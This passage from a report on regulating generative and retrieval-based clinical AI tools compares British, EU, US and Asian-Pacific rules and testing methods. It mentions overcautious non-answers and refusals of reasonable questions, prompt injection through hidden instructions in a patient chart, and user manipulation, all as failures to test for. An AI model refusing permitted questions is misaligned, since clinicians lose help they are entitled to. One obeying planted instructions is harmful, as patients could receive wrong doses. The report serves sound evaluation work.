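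The agency's guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on July 29, 2026, gives a more detailed answer for products that listen to a consultation and write it up, often called AI scribes. They are not medical devices if their only purpose is to transcribe, summarise clinical conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. They are devices if their purpose is to support diagnosis, treatment or prevention, or if they act without a clinician's review, for instance by placing orders (Health Business, *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*).

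The guidance does not cover RAG tools, but it suggests how the agency would treat them. The developer of an assistant that only summarises a chart could argue that it resembles a scribe. An assistant that reads the chart and proposes a dose, such as 2.5 mg, would be a medical device because it supports treatment.

Doctors' groups objected to the guidance. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* points out that the National Health Service (NHS) had previously required suppliers to register their scribes as class I devices before joining its supplier list. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics said the decision relied on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they had not been trained to assess. Class I registration would not have solved that problem, because nobody outside the company checks a class I product before sale. Registration does require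 the company to monitor the product and report incidents, duties that don't apply to scribes outside device law.

The record version would probably be in class I as well. Under the old directives, diagnostic software is in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", and most other software is in class I. A tool that recommends a dose for a known condition does not diagnose. The maker would declare that the tool meets the rules and register it with the MHRA.

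### What the AI Airlock found

The MHRA has used the AI Airlock to test how well these rules suit generative tools. The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox in which companies try out products with the regulator's advice. The agency helped plan the tests, but the developers ran them, so the results are weaker evidence than an independent trial would give.

One product in the pilot was AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, a RAG tool that answers clinicians' questions from the guidelines of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and part of the British National Formulary, the standard UK drug reference. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes a February 2025 comparison of SmartGuideline with ChatGPT-4o. Doctors put questions drawn from those sources to one system or the other without knowing which, and people then checked every answer. In the main test, none of SmartGuideline's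 436 answers contained invented or unsupported information, compared with 23 of ChatGPT-4o's 436 (5.3%).

The result supports retrieval from a curated corpus, but it does not show that the error rate is zero. When a test finds no errors in *n* answers, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/436, or about one answer in 145. The questions also came from the documents in the corpus, so the test provides little evidence about questions those documents do not cover. ChatGPT-4o is also now an old model.

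The first version of SmartGuideline failed to answer 8.5% of questions, partly because strict safety rules made it sensitive to wording. A later version failed on 1.1%. In one case, the tool could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". AutoMedica rated these failures as harmless because the doctor received no information to act on. That is reasonable if the doctor can look elsewhere. But the company counted an omission only when the tool gave no answer even though the information was available. An answer that gave the apixaban dose but left out the warning about ketoconazole would not have counted, although omissions of this kind made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM test.

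AutoMedica also ran 1,000 questions ten times each to see whether the answers changed. On two measures of similarity in meaning, the repeated answers scored 94% and 97%. Such scores can stay high despite a dangerous difference, since "take 5 mg twice a day" and "take 2.5 mg twice a day" are almost the same sentence. A better test for a dosing tool would count how often the dose changes.

The second phase, which ended in March 2026, looked at whether generative products stay within their intended purpose. TORTUS, an AI scribe, is meant to document consultations. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, about 39% of its notes in real clinics contained possible signs of output outside that purpose without active safeguards, and about 20% did with them. A safeguard that removed invented content worked in both the laboratory and the clinic. Another, designed to stop users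 from manipulating the model, worked in the laboratory but made no significant difference in the clinic, where nobody was trying to manipulate it.

These figures are a problem for regulation based on intended purpose, because a maker can honestly market its product as a documentation tool even if it sometimes suggests a diagnosis. The MHRA concluded that disclaimers do not prevent this. According to the law firm Bristows' commentary, *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, the agency now expects companies to design against foreseeable misuse and treats disclaimers only as safety warnings.

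At a workshop, the weight-loss company Numan presented an assistant that gives general advice on diet and habits, which participants accepted as a wellness product. They changed their minds when the assistant also explained a patient's blood results, remembered them over time and tailored its advice to a medical condition, although each feature looked low-risk by itself. They also gave disclaimers much less weight when judging a specific product than when discussing intended purpose in general. The patient version of the dosing tool has much the same combination of features, so a disclaimer that it only offers information would probably not have persuaded them.

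Some questions about what counts as a diagnosis remained open. Telling a patient that she appears to have iron deficiency anaemia is fairly clearly a diagnosis, but it is less clear whether telling her that her haemoglobin is low is one too, since it may lead her to do the same thing. Under the British rules, the answer can decide whether software is in class I or needs an outside assessment.

Workshop participants also expected users to check TORTUS's notes less carefully over time because the tool was right so often, with a precision of 98.9% in real use. The MHRA therefore advises companies to assume that human oversight can weaken during a product's life. In the European and American rules, by contrast, oversight is mainly a feature of the design.

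### What the National Commission recommended

In September 2025, the MHRA set up an independent advisory body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The Commission published 44 recommendations on September 10, 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. In its research, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

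Two of the Commission's proposals could change the legal position of the record version. One is a clearer definition of when software is a device. The other is a classification system that deals with the weaknesses of self-declared class I products, some of which may need more oversight before use. Experts advising the Airlock noted that nobody currently verifies the purpose a class I maker states when it registers.

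The Commission also proposed a staged route to market, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would first run under close supervision in selected hospitals and gain fuller authorisation once it had proved safe there. This would suit an open-ended RAG tool well, but it would expose the first patients to a product with less evidence, so their safety would depend heavily on how closely the hospitals supervised it. The Commission also recommended continuous monitoring, a public source of safety information on each device, and fines for manufacturers that break the rules.

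The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) confirms that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, 2026. This did not change the law. Until Parliament or ministers amend the 2002 regulations, a company can still register a dosing tool in class I based on its own assessment. Some of the commitments are also cautious. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government promised only to explore staged authorisation. The MHRA is due to publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by the end of December 2026 and to consult on definition and classification in 2027. A timetable for all 44 recommendations should follow by spring 2027.

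### Australia, Canada, South Korea and China

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) treats a company that builds a language model into a medical product as the manufacturer, even if another company supplied the model. Its rule for scribes is much like the MHRA's. Software that only transcribes is not a device, but it becomes one if it proposes a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician did not mention. For AI devices, the TGA wants evidence on the training and test data, including whether the data suit Australian patients.

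Since 2021, Australia has exempted decision support software that makes recommendations to health professionals, does not directly process images or signals from other devices, and does not replace clinical judgement. Exempt software is still a medical device. Its maker does not have to enter it on the national register, but must notify the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), meet the basic safety requirements and report serious incidents. The exemption is stricter than the American exclusion, which takes a product out of device law altogether, but less strict than the EU's outside assessment.

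Health Canada issued guidance in 2019, before generative products existed, with an exclusion similar to the American one. The main difference is that the Canadian exclusion also covers software that supports patients and caregivers, not only professionals. The developer of the patient version could therefore argue for exclusion in Canada but not in the United States. However, the software must not replace a professional's judgement, and a patient using it alone at home has no professional present. For machine-learning devices in class II and above, Health Canada's 2025 guidance requests evidence on data, testing, risks and monitoring.

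South Korea was one of the first countries to write guidance specifically for generative AI devices, in January 2025. Whether a product is a device depends on its medical purpose. Under the guidance, applicants should define the product's use and support it with performance and clinical evidence, and they must control the risk of invented output. Earlier guidance from the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, issued in 2017, is also relevant to retrieval because it said device law did not cover software that helps doctors find treatments in existing literature and guidelines. Korean hospitals could therefore use Watson for Oncology, an IBM product that matched cancer patients to published treatment options, without device approval.

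In China, whether AI software counts as a medical device depends on the kind of data it processes. Under guidance from 2021, it is a device if its core function is to analyse data that medical devices produce, such as scans and waveforms, for a medical use. Software that works on a patient's description of symptoms or the written conclusions of a test report is not a device, but other rules still apply to it. For example, China has banned the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically in online care since 2022.

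Device status does not depend on the quality of the corpus in any of the four countries. The FDA, by contrast, expects decision support to rely on well-understood and accepted sources to stay outside device law. An Australian or Canadian company could meet the conditions described above with a poor corpus, though in Australia it would still be responsible for the product's safety.

### Principles without binding force

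Regulators from all these countries, the United States and the EU belong to the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. In January 2025, it agreed on ten principles of good machine learning practice, developed from a list that the American, Canadian and British regulators published in 2021. Several apply directly to a RAG tool. Developers should keep test data separate from training data, use data that represent the intended patients, and test the product in clinically relevant conditions. They should also assess how well the human and the AI perform together, which the CORA experiment did and most product comparisons do not.

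The principles are not binding on companies or the forum's members, and each regulator decides whether to put them into its own rules. They cover how to build and test a device, so they do not settle whether a product is a device, the question on which these countries differ most.

### The record version in six markets

The table covers what would happen if the company offered the record version, which searches both the literature and the patient's chart, to hospitals in each of these places. No regulator has ruled on this exact product, so the entries are based on the rules described above.

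| Market | Is it a device? | Check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Yes, probably class I | The maker declares conformity and registers the product |
| Northern Ireland | Yes, class IIa or IIb | A notified body assesses it |
| Australia | Yes, but probably exempt from registration | The maker notifies the regulator |
| Canada | Probably not | None under device law |
| South Korea | Uncertain | Government review, if it is a device above the lowest class |
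| China | Probably not, if it reads only text | None under device law |

The uncertain cases depend on small details of design. In South Korea, a tool that finds the dosing rule and shows it beside the patient's details resembles Watson for Oncology. A tool that states the dose looks more like one that makes a treatment decision, and the 2025 guidance would then apply. In China, a regulator might count the creatinine result as device data because a laboratory analyser produced it, even though it is a number in a text record.

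The company would also have to change the corpus for each market. The British label gives the same dose as the EU's, so a tool that still searched the American label would recommend twice the correct dose in both London and Belfast. A notified body might catch the mistake before the product went on sale in Belfast, but in London the company would have to catch it itself.

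## What evidence is needed before the tool is used on patients?

US device law in practice requires no evidence for the literature and record versions of the dosing tool, and the company can sell both without submitting test results to the FDA. The ECG, emergency and patient versions need FDA authorisation before they can be sold. The EU requires a clinical evaluation for every version that counts as a device.

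Neither jurisdiction has set a maximum error rate for generated answers. In August 2026 the FDA opened a public discussion on testing generative devices, but it has adopted nothing so far. A company that wants good evidence has to design most of the tests itself.

### The binding requirements

Most devices that need FDA review take the 510(k) route. Under the FDA's guidance, the company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, which is a device already legally on the market. The two products must have the same intended use, and either the same technology or a difference that raises no new kind of safety question. Predicates already exist for software that detects atrial fibrillation on an ECG, so this route might suit that part of the ECG version.

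A device with no predicate can take the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. The FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), a binding rule, allows the agency to authorise it in class I or II. The device can then serve as a predicate for later products. The emergency version would probably take this route, unless the FDA thought it risky enough for class III. Class III devices generally need premarket approval. To get it, the company must provide valid scientific evidence, often from clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

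None of the three routes includes a standard test for language models. In early 2025 the FDA published non-binding draft recommendations on what a submission for an AI-enabled device should contain.

In the EU, the MDR requires the manufacturer to assess clinical data on its device and to justify how much evidence the intended purpose requires. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group in 2020 divides the evidence for software into three parts. For the record version, the manufacturer would show that the dosing rule is medically sound, that the software applies it reliably to the data it receives, and that the results are still sound when the intended doctors use the tool for the intended patients. The first part is easy because large trials of apixaban already support the label, but the other two need evidence about the tool itself.

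A manufacturer may also use clinical data from an equivalent device, but the MDR requires, among other things, that the two devices have similar software algorithms. That would be hard to show for products with different language models and corpora. For class III devices, which may include the emergency version, the MDR normally requires a clinical investigation, meaning a study on people.

### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

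The closest American precedent is UpDoc, an app that talks to adults with type 2 diabetes about their insulin. The FDA received the company's 510(k) submission on September 29, 2025 and cleared the app 85 days later, on December 23 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*). The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 the company announced UpDoc was the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models.

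The agency cleared the software for a narrow use. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a health professional first enters a plan for each patient, with the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports blood glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software works out the next insulin instruction from the professional's settings. The predicate, a product called d-Nav, had the same intended use.

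The FDA does not mention a language model in the summary. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, an analysis by a consultancy that prepares such submissions, relies instead on the manufacturer's patent, which describes a language model that handles the conversation and a separate clinical algorithm that sets the dose. The FDA also does not mention retrieval, and nothing in the summary's product description resembles a search through a corpus. UpDoc's clearance is therefore weak support for a tool that looks up a dosing rule in a document and writes the answer itself.

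The evidence was also thin by the standards of a drug trial. The FDA's summary has "Not applicable" under both non-clinical performance and clinical studies. The FDA relied on the software documentation and on usability studies in which patients and professionals used the app for critical tasks. This is defensible for the dose, since the software only follows a plan that a professional wrote. But the public record has no figure for how often the app makes errors in conversation, such as recording a glucose reading of 150 as 115. Digital Health Insights cites a 2023 paper in which the technology shortened the time to an optimal insulin dose compared with standard care, but the FDA's summary does not draw on it.

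People who follow the field closely disagree about what UpDoc is. MedTech Dive wrote in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

The dosing company could copy the design. A few lines of ordinary code could count how many of the three characteristics the patient has and return 5 mg or 2.5 mg, while the RAG part finds the label and quotes it. Three yes-or-no characteristics make eight combinations, so the company could test every one. But this code answers only one question, and doctors will ask the tool thousands of others.

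### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on August 18, 2026, and accepted comments until October 19. On the paper's web page, the agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change and does not set out the evidence the FDA will expect in future submissions. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal authority to do what it describes.

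FDA guidance may take a long time. Covington notes that the agency issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance documents came only years later. In the meantime, individual clearances may show more about what the FDA expects than any document does.

The paper starts with a grid for judging risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it in detail. The horizontal axis is what the software does, in four steps:

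- it gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for future heart disease;
- it directs an action, such as telling a patient to go to the emergency department;
- it acts under a clinician's supervision;
- it acts alone.

The vertical axis shows how bad the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low on this axis, and advice on adjusting insulin is high. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat ranks lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

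The FDA has not placed an apixaban tool on this grid, so the table shows where the five versions would probably go. The grid is only for devices, but the table includes the literature version for comparison.

| Version | Activity | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | Non-directive, as long as it explains the label in general terms | A doctor may apply the wrong rule, with a stroke or a bleed as the result |
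| Record | Action-directing | The same, though the doctor can compare the answer with the chart |
| ECG | Action-directing once it proposes a dose | The same, and a missed diagnosis leaves the patient untreated |
| Emergency | Action-directing | The patient may die before anyone notices |
| Patient | Action-directing | The man may change his own dose with no professional involved |

The five differ little on the vertical axis, because a wrong dose of an anticoagulant can be severe whoever asked for it. They differ mostly in how far the tool directs the decision and whether the reader can tell that it is wrong. The FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk because patients may be less able to spot errors, and it has asked the same about generalists who use a tool meant for specialists, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach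 for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The record version would move a step to the right if it sent the prescription to the pharmacy once the doctor approved it.

A chat can also move along the grid. A doctor might begin by asking the literature version how the label sets the dose and end by asking what this man should take. The FDA therefore wants to judge whole conversations. In its view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive answer less directive.

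The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, supports the two axes but not a presumption that patient tools are riskier. It contrasts a tool that gives a patient something to raise at a future visit with one that recommends changing a medication immediately. The distinction is fair, because a patient version that told the man to ask about his kidney function at his next appointment would be much safer than one that told him to halve his dose tonight.

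Covington notes that the FDA has not told manufacturers how much evidence each region of the grid would need, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III. The Chamber fears that with sharp boundaries, a small difference in wording would lead to a much heavier burden, and companies would design around the boundaries instead of reducing the risk.

### What the benchmarks would cover

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evidence, with two stages, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Benchmarking means running the product through large sets of test cases without using it on patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a company would choose among them based on the device's use and risk. The right-hand column below applies the elements to apixaban, using examples that don't come from the FDA.

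| Element | What it could mean for the dosing tool |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | The man mentions black stools halfway through a chat. The tool should send him to urgent care, but not for every small bruise |
| Staying within scope | A document in the chart contains hidden instructions, and the tool ignores them |
| Uncertainty and deferral | The last creatinine is a year old, and the tool tells the doctor so |
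| Clinical knowledge | The answer includes the warning about ketoconazole |
| Gathering information | The chart has no weight, and the tool asks for one |
| Calculation | The tool gets the creatinine clearance right and queries a weight of 700 kg |
| Communication | The patient understands the answer, and the doctor does not trust it too readily |
| Robustness | The dose stays the same when someone rewords the question or reorders the notes |
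| Subgroups | Answers are as good for someone who writes in dialect or reads poorly |
| Agentic conduct | The tool notices that a laboratory search failed, and asks before it sends anything |

Both kinds of escalation error count. A tool that sends everyone to the emergency department fails, and so does one that refuses reasonable questions.

The company would test the product that users will have, not "the foundation model standing alone or other isolated subcomponent", as the FDA puts it in a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. A high medical exam score for the supplier's model would therefore be weak evidence of how the dosing tool performs. The company would have to test its own corpus, document-splitting method and instructions together with the model.

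This rule is sound, but the company may still need facts that only the model's supplier has. The FDA has suggested a voluntary master file, in which a supplier would confidentially describe its model's architecture, the origins of its training data and its known failures in health care. Device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledged that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

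None of the ten elements explicitly covers retrieval. A failure under "clinical knowledge" could mean that the search missed the relevant passage or that the model did not use it, and the score would not show which.

### From test cases to real patients

Benchmarks cannot show how a tool behaves in a busy clinic, so the second stage uses real cases or real people. Innolitics gives the five forms in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

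- **Retrospective evaluation** runs the tool on old patient data. For the record version, this could reveal how often it relies on an outdated weight.
- **Shadow deployment** runs it on live cases but hides the answers from the people giving care. A hospital could compare the tool's doses with those its doctors prescribed that week.
- **Standardised patients** are trained actors. One of them could play the worried man at home and see what the patient version tells him.
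- **Clinician adjudication** has doctors judge the tool's output on real cases, with or without knowing where it came from.
- **Prospective studies** follow patients forward in time, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study. For the record version, shadow deployment can expose wrong doses without harming anyone, but it cannot measure how many wrong answers doctors would accept, because no doctor reads the answers during the test. The CORA experiment suggests that much of the danger comes from doctors accepting wrong answers. A company should therefore add a study with doctors, even a simulated one, before it relies on them to catch errors.

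Testing the tool also requires deciding what counts as a good answer. For open-ended questions, the FDA has suggested comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". The second standard would be easier to meet but harder to defend, because a tool that gets the apixaban rule wrong can repeat the mistake for everyone who asks, whereas a doctor who makes the same mistake harms her own patients.

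### Should software be tested like a doctor?

The FDA has suggested regulating generative AI medical devices with a "board exam" model (Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). It took the idea from medical training, where exams are followed by supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. The idea is disputed. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice.

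The case for it is practical, because nobody can test an open-ended tool on every possible question. A well-chosen sample has to be enough, as it is for medical students, who aren't tested on every patient they might meet. Innolitics also favors a common exam because it would give reviewers scores they could compare across products. At present each company can write its own test and choose how to count errors. Innolitics makes its money from device submissions and has argued since 2024 for lighter evidence requirements before sale, so it has an interest here, but its point about comparison is right.

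The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. The Chamber wants the FDA to test defined tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to require companies to report where a system is unreliable. In practice, this is close to the ten elements, and the disagreement is mostly over what people may conclude when a system passes.

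The Chamber has the better argument on that question. Exams work for doctors partly because related abilities usually occur together in people. A doctor who can list the signs that a leg ulcer needs referral will also understand the phrase "referral criteria". SmartGuideline, the British guideline tool, could list the signs but in one case failed to interpret the phrase. A good result on one question is weaker evidence of how software will handle similar questions, so an exam for software needs many more questions, many of them slight variations of each other.

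Others doubt that the FDA should take this approach at all. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports unease among some legal experts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. In the United States, the states license doctors. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because, they say, developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

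The most useful criticism is more technical and comes from Lenz, an adviser on device regulation, in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). She observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what engineers already call verification and validation. She finds the methods reasonable but sees no account of how a company should set the standard its product has to reach, which she thinks should come before the discussion of risk and testing. For the dosing tool, someone would have to decide whether one harmful answer in a thousand is acceptable, and the FDA has given no figure.

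### Testing the search and the writing separately

A company that makes a RAG tool needs two sets of tests, one for the tool's parts and one for the whole tool. Testing the parts shows what to repair. Three measures are standard.

retrieval recall = relevant passages retrieved / all relevant passages in the corpus

retrieval precision = relevant passages retrieved / all passages retrieved

faithfulness = statements that the retrieved passages support / all statements in the answer

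Suppose a complete answer about the 78-year-old man needs five passages: the dosing rule, the ketoconazole warning, his latest creatinine, his weight and his medication list. The search returns ten passages, including four of these five. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/10, or 40%. If the tool then writes five statements and the passages support all of them, faithfulness is 100%.

Whether this answer is safe depends on which passage is missing. The tool might ask for the weight if that is missing, but if the ketoconazole warning is missing, the dose could be wrong and none of the three scores would look alarming. Recall counts every passage equally, so the company should also report recall separately for passages whose absence could hurt someone.

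Recall also takes a lot of work to measure, because someone must first find all the relevant passages, which for a long chart means reading the chart. Returning more passages usually raises recall, but it lowers precision and gives the model more irrelevant text that it could draw on.

To test the language model separately from the search, the company can give it the correct passages directly. If the tool gets 98% of doses right this way but only 88% with its own search, the search accounts for ten of the twelve percentage points lost, and a better language model would recover at most two. It is also worth giving the model a withdrawn label, or only half of the dosing rule, to see whether it flags the problem.

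### Why 90% recall and 95% faithfulness do not make 95% of answers safe

These scores count passages and statements, while a patient receives a whole answer. Take a simple case in which every answer needs three passages and contains five statements. Recall is 90% and faithfulness is 95%. If failures occur independently of each other, then

chance that all three passages are found = 0.90³ ≈ 73%

chance that all five statements have support = 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

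chance of both = 0.73 × 0.77 ≈ 56%

So a little over half of the answers would be both complete and fully supported.

Failures are rarely independent. A hard question may cause several in the same answer, which leaves more of the other answers free of failures. If all the missed passages and unsupported statements were in the same tenth of the answers, 90% of answers would have neither problem. In the worst case, each failure affects a different answer and the share falls to 45%. The same two scores are therefore consistent with any share between 45% and 90%, but not with 95%.

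Even this figure does not measure how safe the tool is. Some failures are harmless, such as when the model adds a true statement that is not in the passages. And a complete and faithful answer can still be dangerous if the label is out of date or the patient's recorded weight is wrong. The only way to learn how often the tool gives harmful answers is to have qualified people read whole answers and count the harmful ones.

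### What no errors in 300 cases proves

Suppose the company does this for 300 independent cases and finds no harmful error. If the true rate of harmful errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, so a tool that gives a harmful answer to one question in a hundred has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Setting the expression equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, as in SmartGuideline's test. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 cases the limit is 1%, so if doctors then asked the tool 10,000 similar questions a month, it could give about 100 harmful answers a month despite its perfect score.

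A single harmful error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, the company would need 3,000 cases without a harmful error. If three doctors read each answer, they would have to do 9,000 readings in total. Studies of this size are hard for small companies. Lenz expects sample size to be the main challenge in clinical confirmation, and the FDA has asked for advice on it.

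Independence matters as much as the number of cases. Testing three rewordings of each question for 100 patients gives 300 results, but if the tool tends to treat all three rewordings alike, those results provide little more evidence than 100 cases would, and the limit is closer to 3%. The cases must also resemble those the tool will be used on, because results on textbook questions prove very little about how it handles messy charts.

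Error rates for subgroups are even less certain because each subgroup has fewer patients. If only 30 of the 300 patients have severe kidney disease and the tool makes no errors among them, its true error rate in that group could still be nearly 10%. These are the patients for whom the American and European doses can differ. A company that wants to make a claim about them has to recruit more of them.

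A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a tool that gets this man's dose wrong one time in 20 will pass a single check 95% of the time. Ten runs have only a 40% chance of catching the error, and it takes 59 runs to reach 95%. For a tool that gives doses, it makes sense to run a few critical cases many times and the rest a few times each. These extra runs test whether the tool is consistent on the same case, so they do not count as extra patients.

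Making small changes to a test case takes little effort and can reveal many errors. Under the American label, the man gets 5 mg at age 78. If the testers change only his age, to 80, he meets two of the three conditions and the tool's answer must become 2.5 mg. Changing only his name must leave the answer at 5 mg.

### When the model has seen the exam

Language models learn from huge amounts of public text, including published medical exam questions, so a model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. The FDA's paper lists this problem, known as contamination, among the weaknesses of public benchmarks. Innolitics mentions two others from the same list. Old benchmarks become saturated, meaning every product scores near the top, and their questions may not represent real patients.

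A RAG tool that searches the open web may also find the exam together with its answers, which would inflate its score without anyone intending it. Questions written from the tool's own corpus, like SmartGuideline's, make the test too easy as well.

The best protection is a set of new cases that neither the company nor the model's supplier has seen. The CORA study used newly written questions, but recent charts from a hospital that took no part in development would work equally well. The need for unseen cases conflicts somewhat with the idea of a common exam, because an exam that everyone uses will eventually leak. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test sets. These organisations could keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

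### Letting a model do the grading

Because doctors' time is expensive, companies increasingly use one language model to grade another. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes this as one of three basic methods, along with benchmarks and human evaluation. According to an FDA summary of an advisory committee meeting, FDA scientist Dr. Badano warned that benchmarks can lead to overfitting, that expert review is costly and subjective, and that automated graders need careful oversight to avoid leakage between models.

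The FDA seems open to using language models as graders. In its discussion paper, it asks for adjudicators independent of both the company and the model's developer, even when the adjudicator is itself a language model. This condition is sensible because a grader from the same model family as the tool may make the same errors and mark a wrong dose as correct.

Even an independent grader can misstate the error rate when harmful errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and a good grader catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers. It would flag 9 or 10 harmful answers and about 50 safe ones, so five out of six flags would be false alarms. The company would then report an error rate of nearly 6% when the true rate is 1%. A more lenient grader would instead understate the error rate and make a dangerous tool look safe.

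A model grader is therefore better at sorting answers for review than at measuring how often they are harmful. Doctors can review every answer it flags, plus a random sample of those it passes, and estimate the true rate from both. Innolitics proposes a similar method in which people mark 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and the model grades the rest. This saves work, but the 1,000 must include enough harmful answers to show that the model can recognise them.

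### What a published study should report

Researchers have agreed on checklists that make such studies easier to judge, because readers can see what the researchers did. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies of language models in medicine generally, CHART (2025) covers studies of chatbots that give health advice, and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials of AI. The checklists are voluntary unless a journal requires them, and a study can follow every item and still reach a poor result.

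Test reports on RAG tools can easily leave out the most important details. Readers need the exact version of the foundation model, the date of the test, the instructions the tool gave the model, the version of the corpus and the number of passages the search returned. They also need to know who wrote the questions, who graded the answers, how many times each question was run, and whether the percentages refer to statements or to whole answers.

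A hospital can ask for the same list before it buys a tool, even one that no regulator has reviewed. If the company cannot say which model version produced its published results, the hospital cannot know whether those results apply to the product being sold.

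## What must be monitored in use, and when does an update need a new review?

Once a tool is on the market as a medical device, its manufacturer must report serious harm to regulators, within 30 days in the United States and usually within 15 in the EU. EU law also requires the manufacturer to look for problems and write regular safety reports. Adding a revised drug label to the corpus normally needs no new review, but replacing the foundation model often does. Device law imposes none of these duties on a tool that is not a device.

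Regulators wrote most of these rules for products that rarely change and whose failures are easy to see, but a RAG tool can change every night and its failures may look like ordinary medical advice.

### Reporting and quality rules in the United States

A manufacturer must report to the FDA when it learns of information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 work days. A doctor's private office doesn't have to report, although anyone may do so voluntarily.

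The FDA's quality-system rule, which took effect in its current form on February 2, 2026, requires manufacturers to collect feedback, investigate complaints and correct the causes. Lenz points out that a design change after release triggers new verification under the rule, but a generative product may drift without any discrete change. The FDA can attach monitoring conditions to an authorisation or order a study of certain higher-risk devices, but no general FDA rule requires manufacturers to keep testing a device in use.

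### Surveillance and incident reports in the EU

The MDR requires every manufacturer to have a surveillance plan and to gather data on its device actively, instead of waiting for complaints. For a class I device, the manufacturer must update its report on this data when necessary. For class IIa, it must update a fuller safety report at least every two years, and for classes IIb and III at least once a year.

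The deadlines for reporting individual incidents are mostly shorter than in the United States. They run from the day the manufacturer becomes aware of the event.

| Event | Report to the FDA | Report to the EU authority |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 calendar days | 10 days |
| Serious injury or deterioration in health | 30 calendar days | 15 days, or 10 if nobody anticipated it |
| Fault that caused no serious harm but could | 30 calendar days | 15 days |
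| Wider danger to the public | 5 work days, if the company must act to prevent it | 2 days |

The MDR explicitly covers indirect harm, which matters for software that only gives advice. It also requires a trend report when less serious incidents become significantly more frequent or severe and could change the balance of benefit and risk. A rise in minor dosing errors could qualify even if no single error hurt anyone, so the company has to count these errors to detect a rise.

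### What Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act add

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. A device manufacturer can build this monitoring into its existing MDR system, and MDCG (2025) confirms that manufacturers may combine the testing, reporting and documentation for both laws.

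Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and some other events. For medical devices, it limits this duty to breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If a wrong dose injures a patient, the company therefore reports it to the authorities under the MDR. If the dosing tool gave systematically worse answers to patients of one ethnic origin, the company might also have to report under the AI Act.

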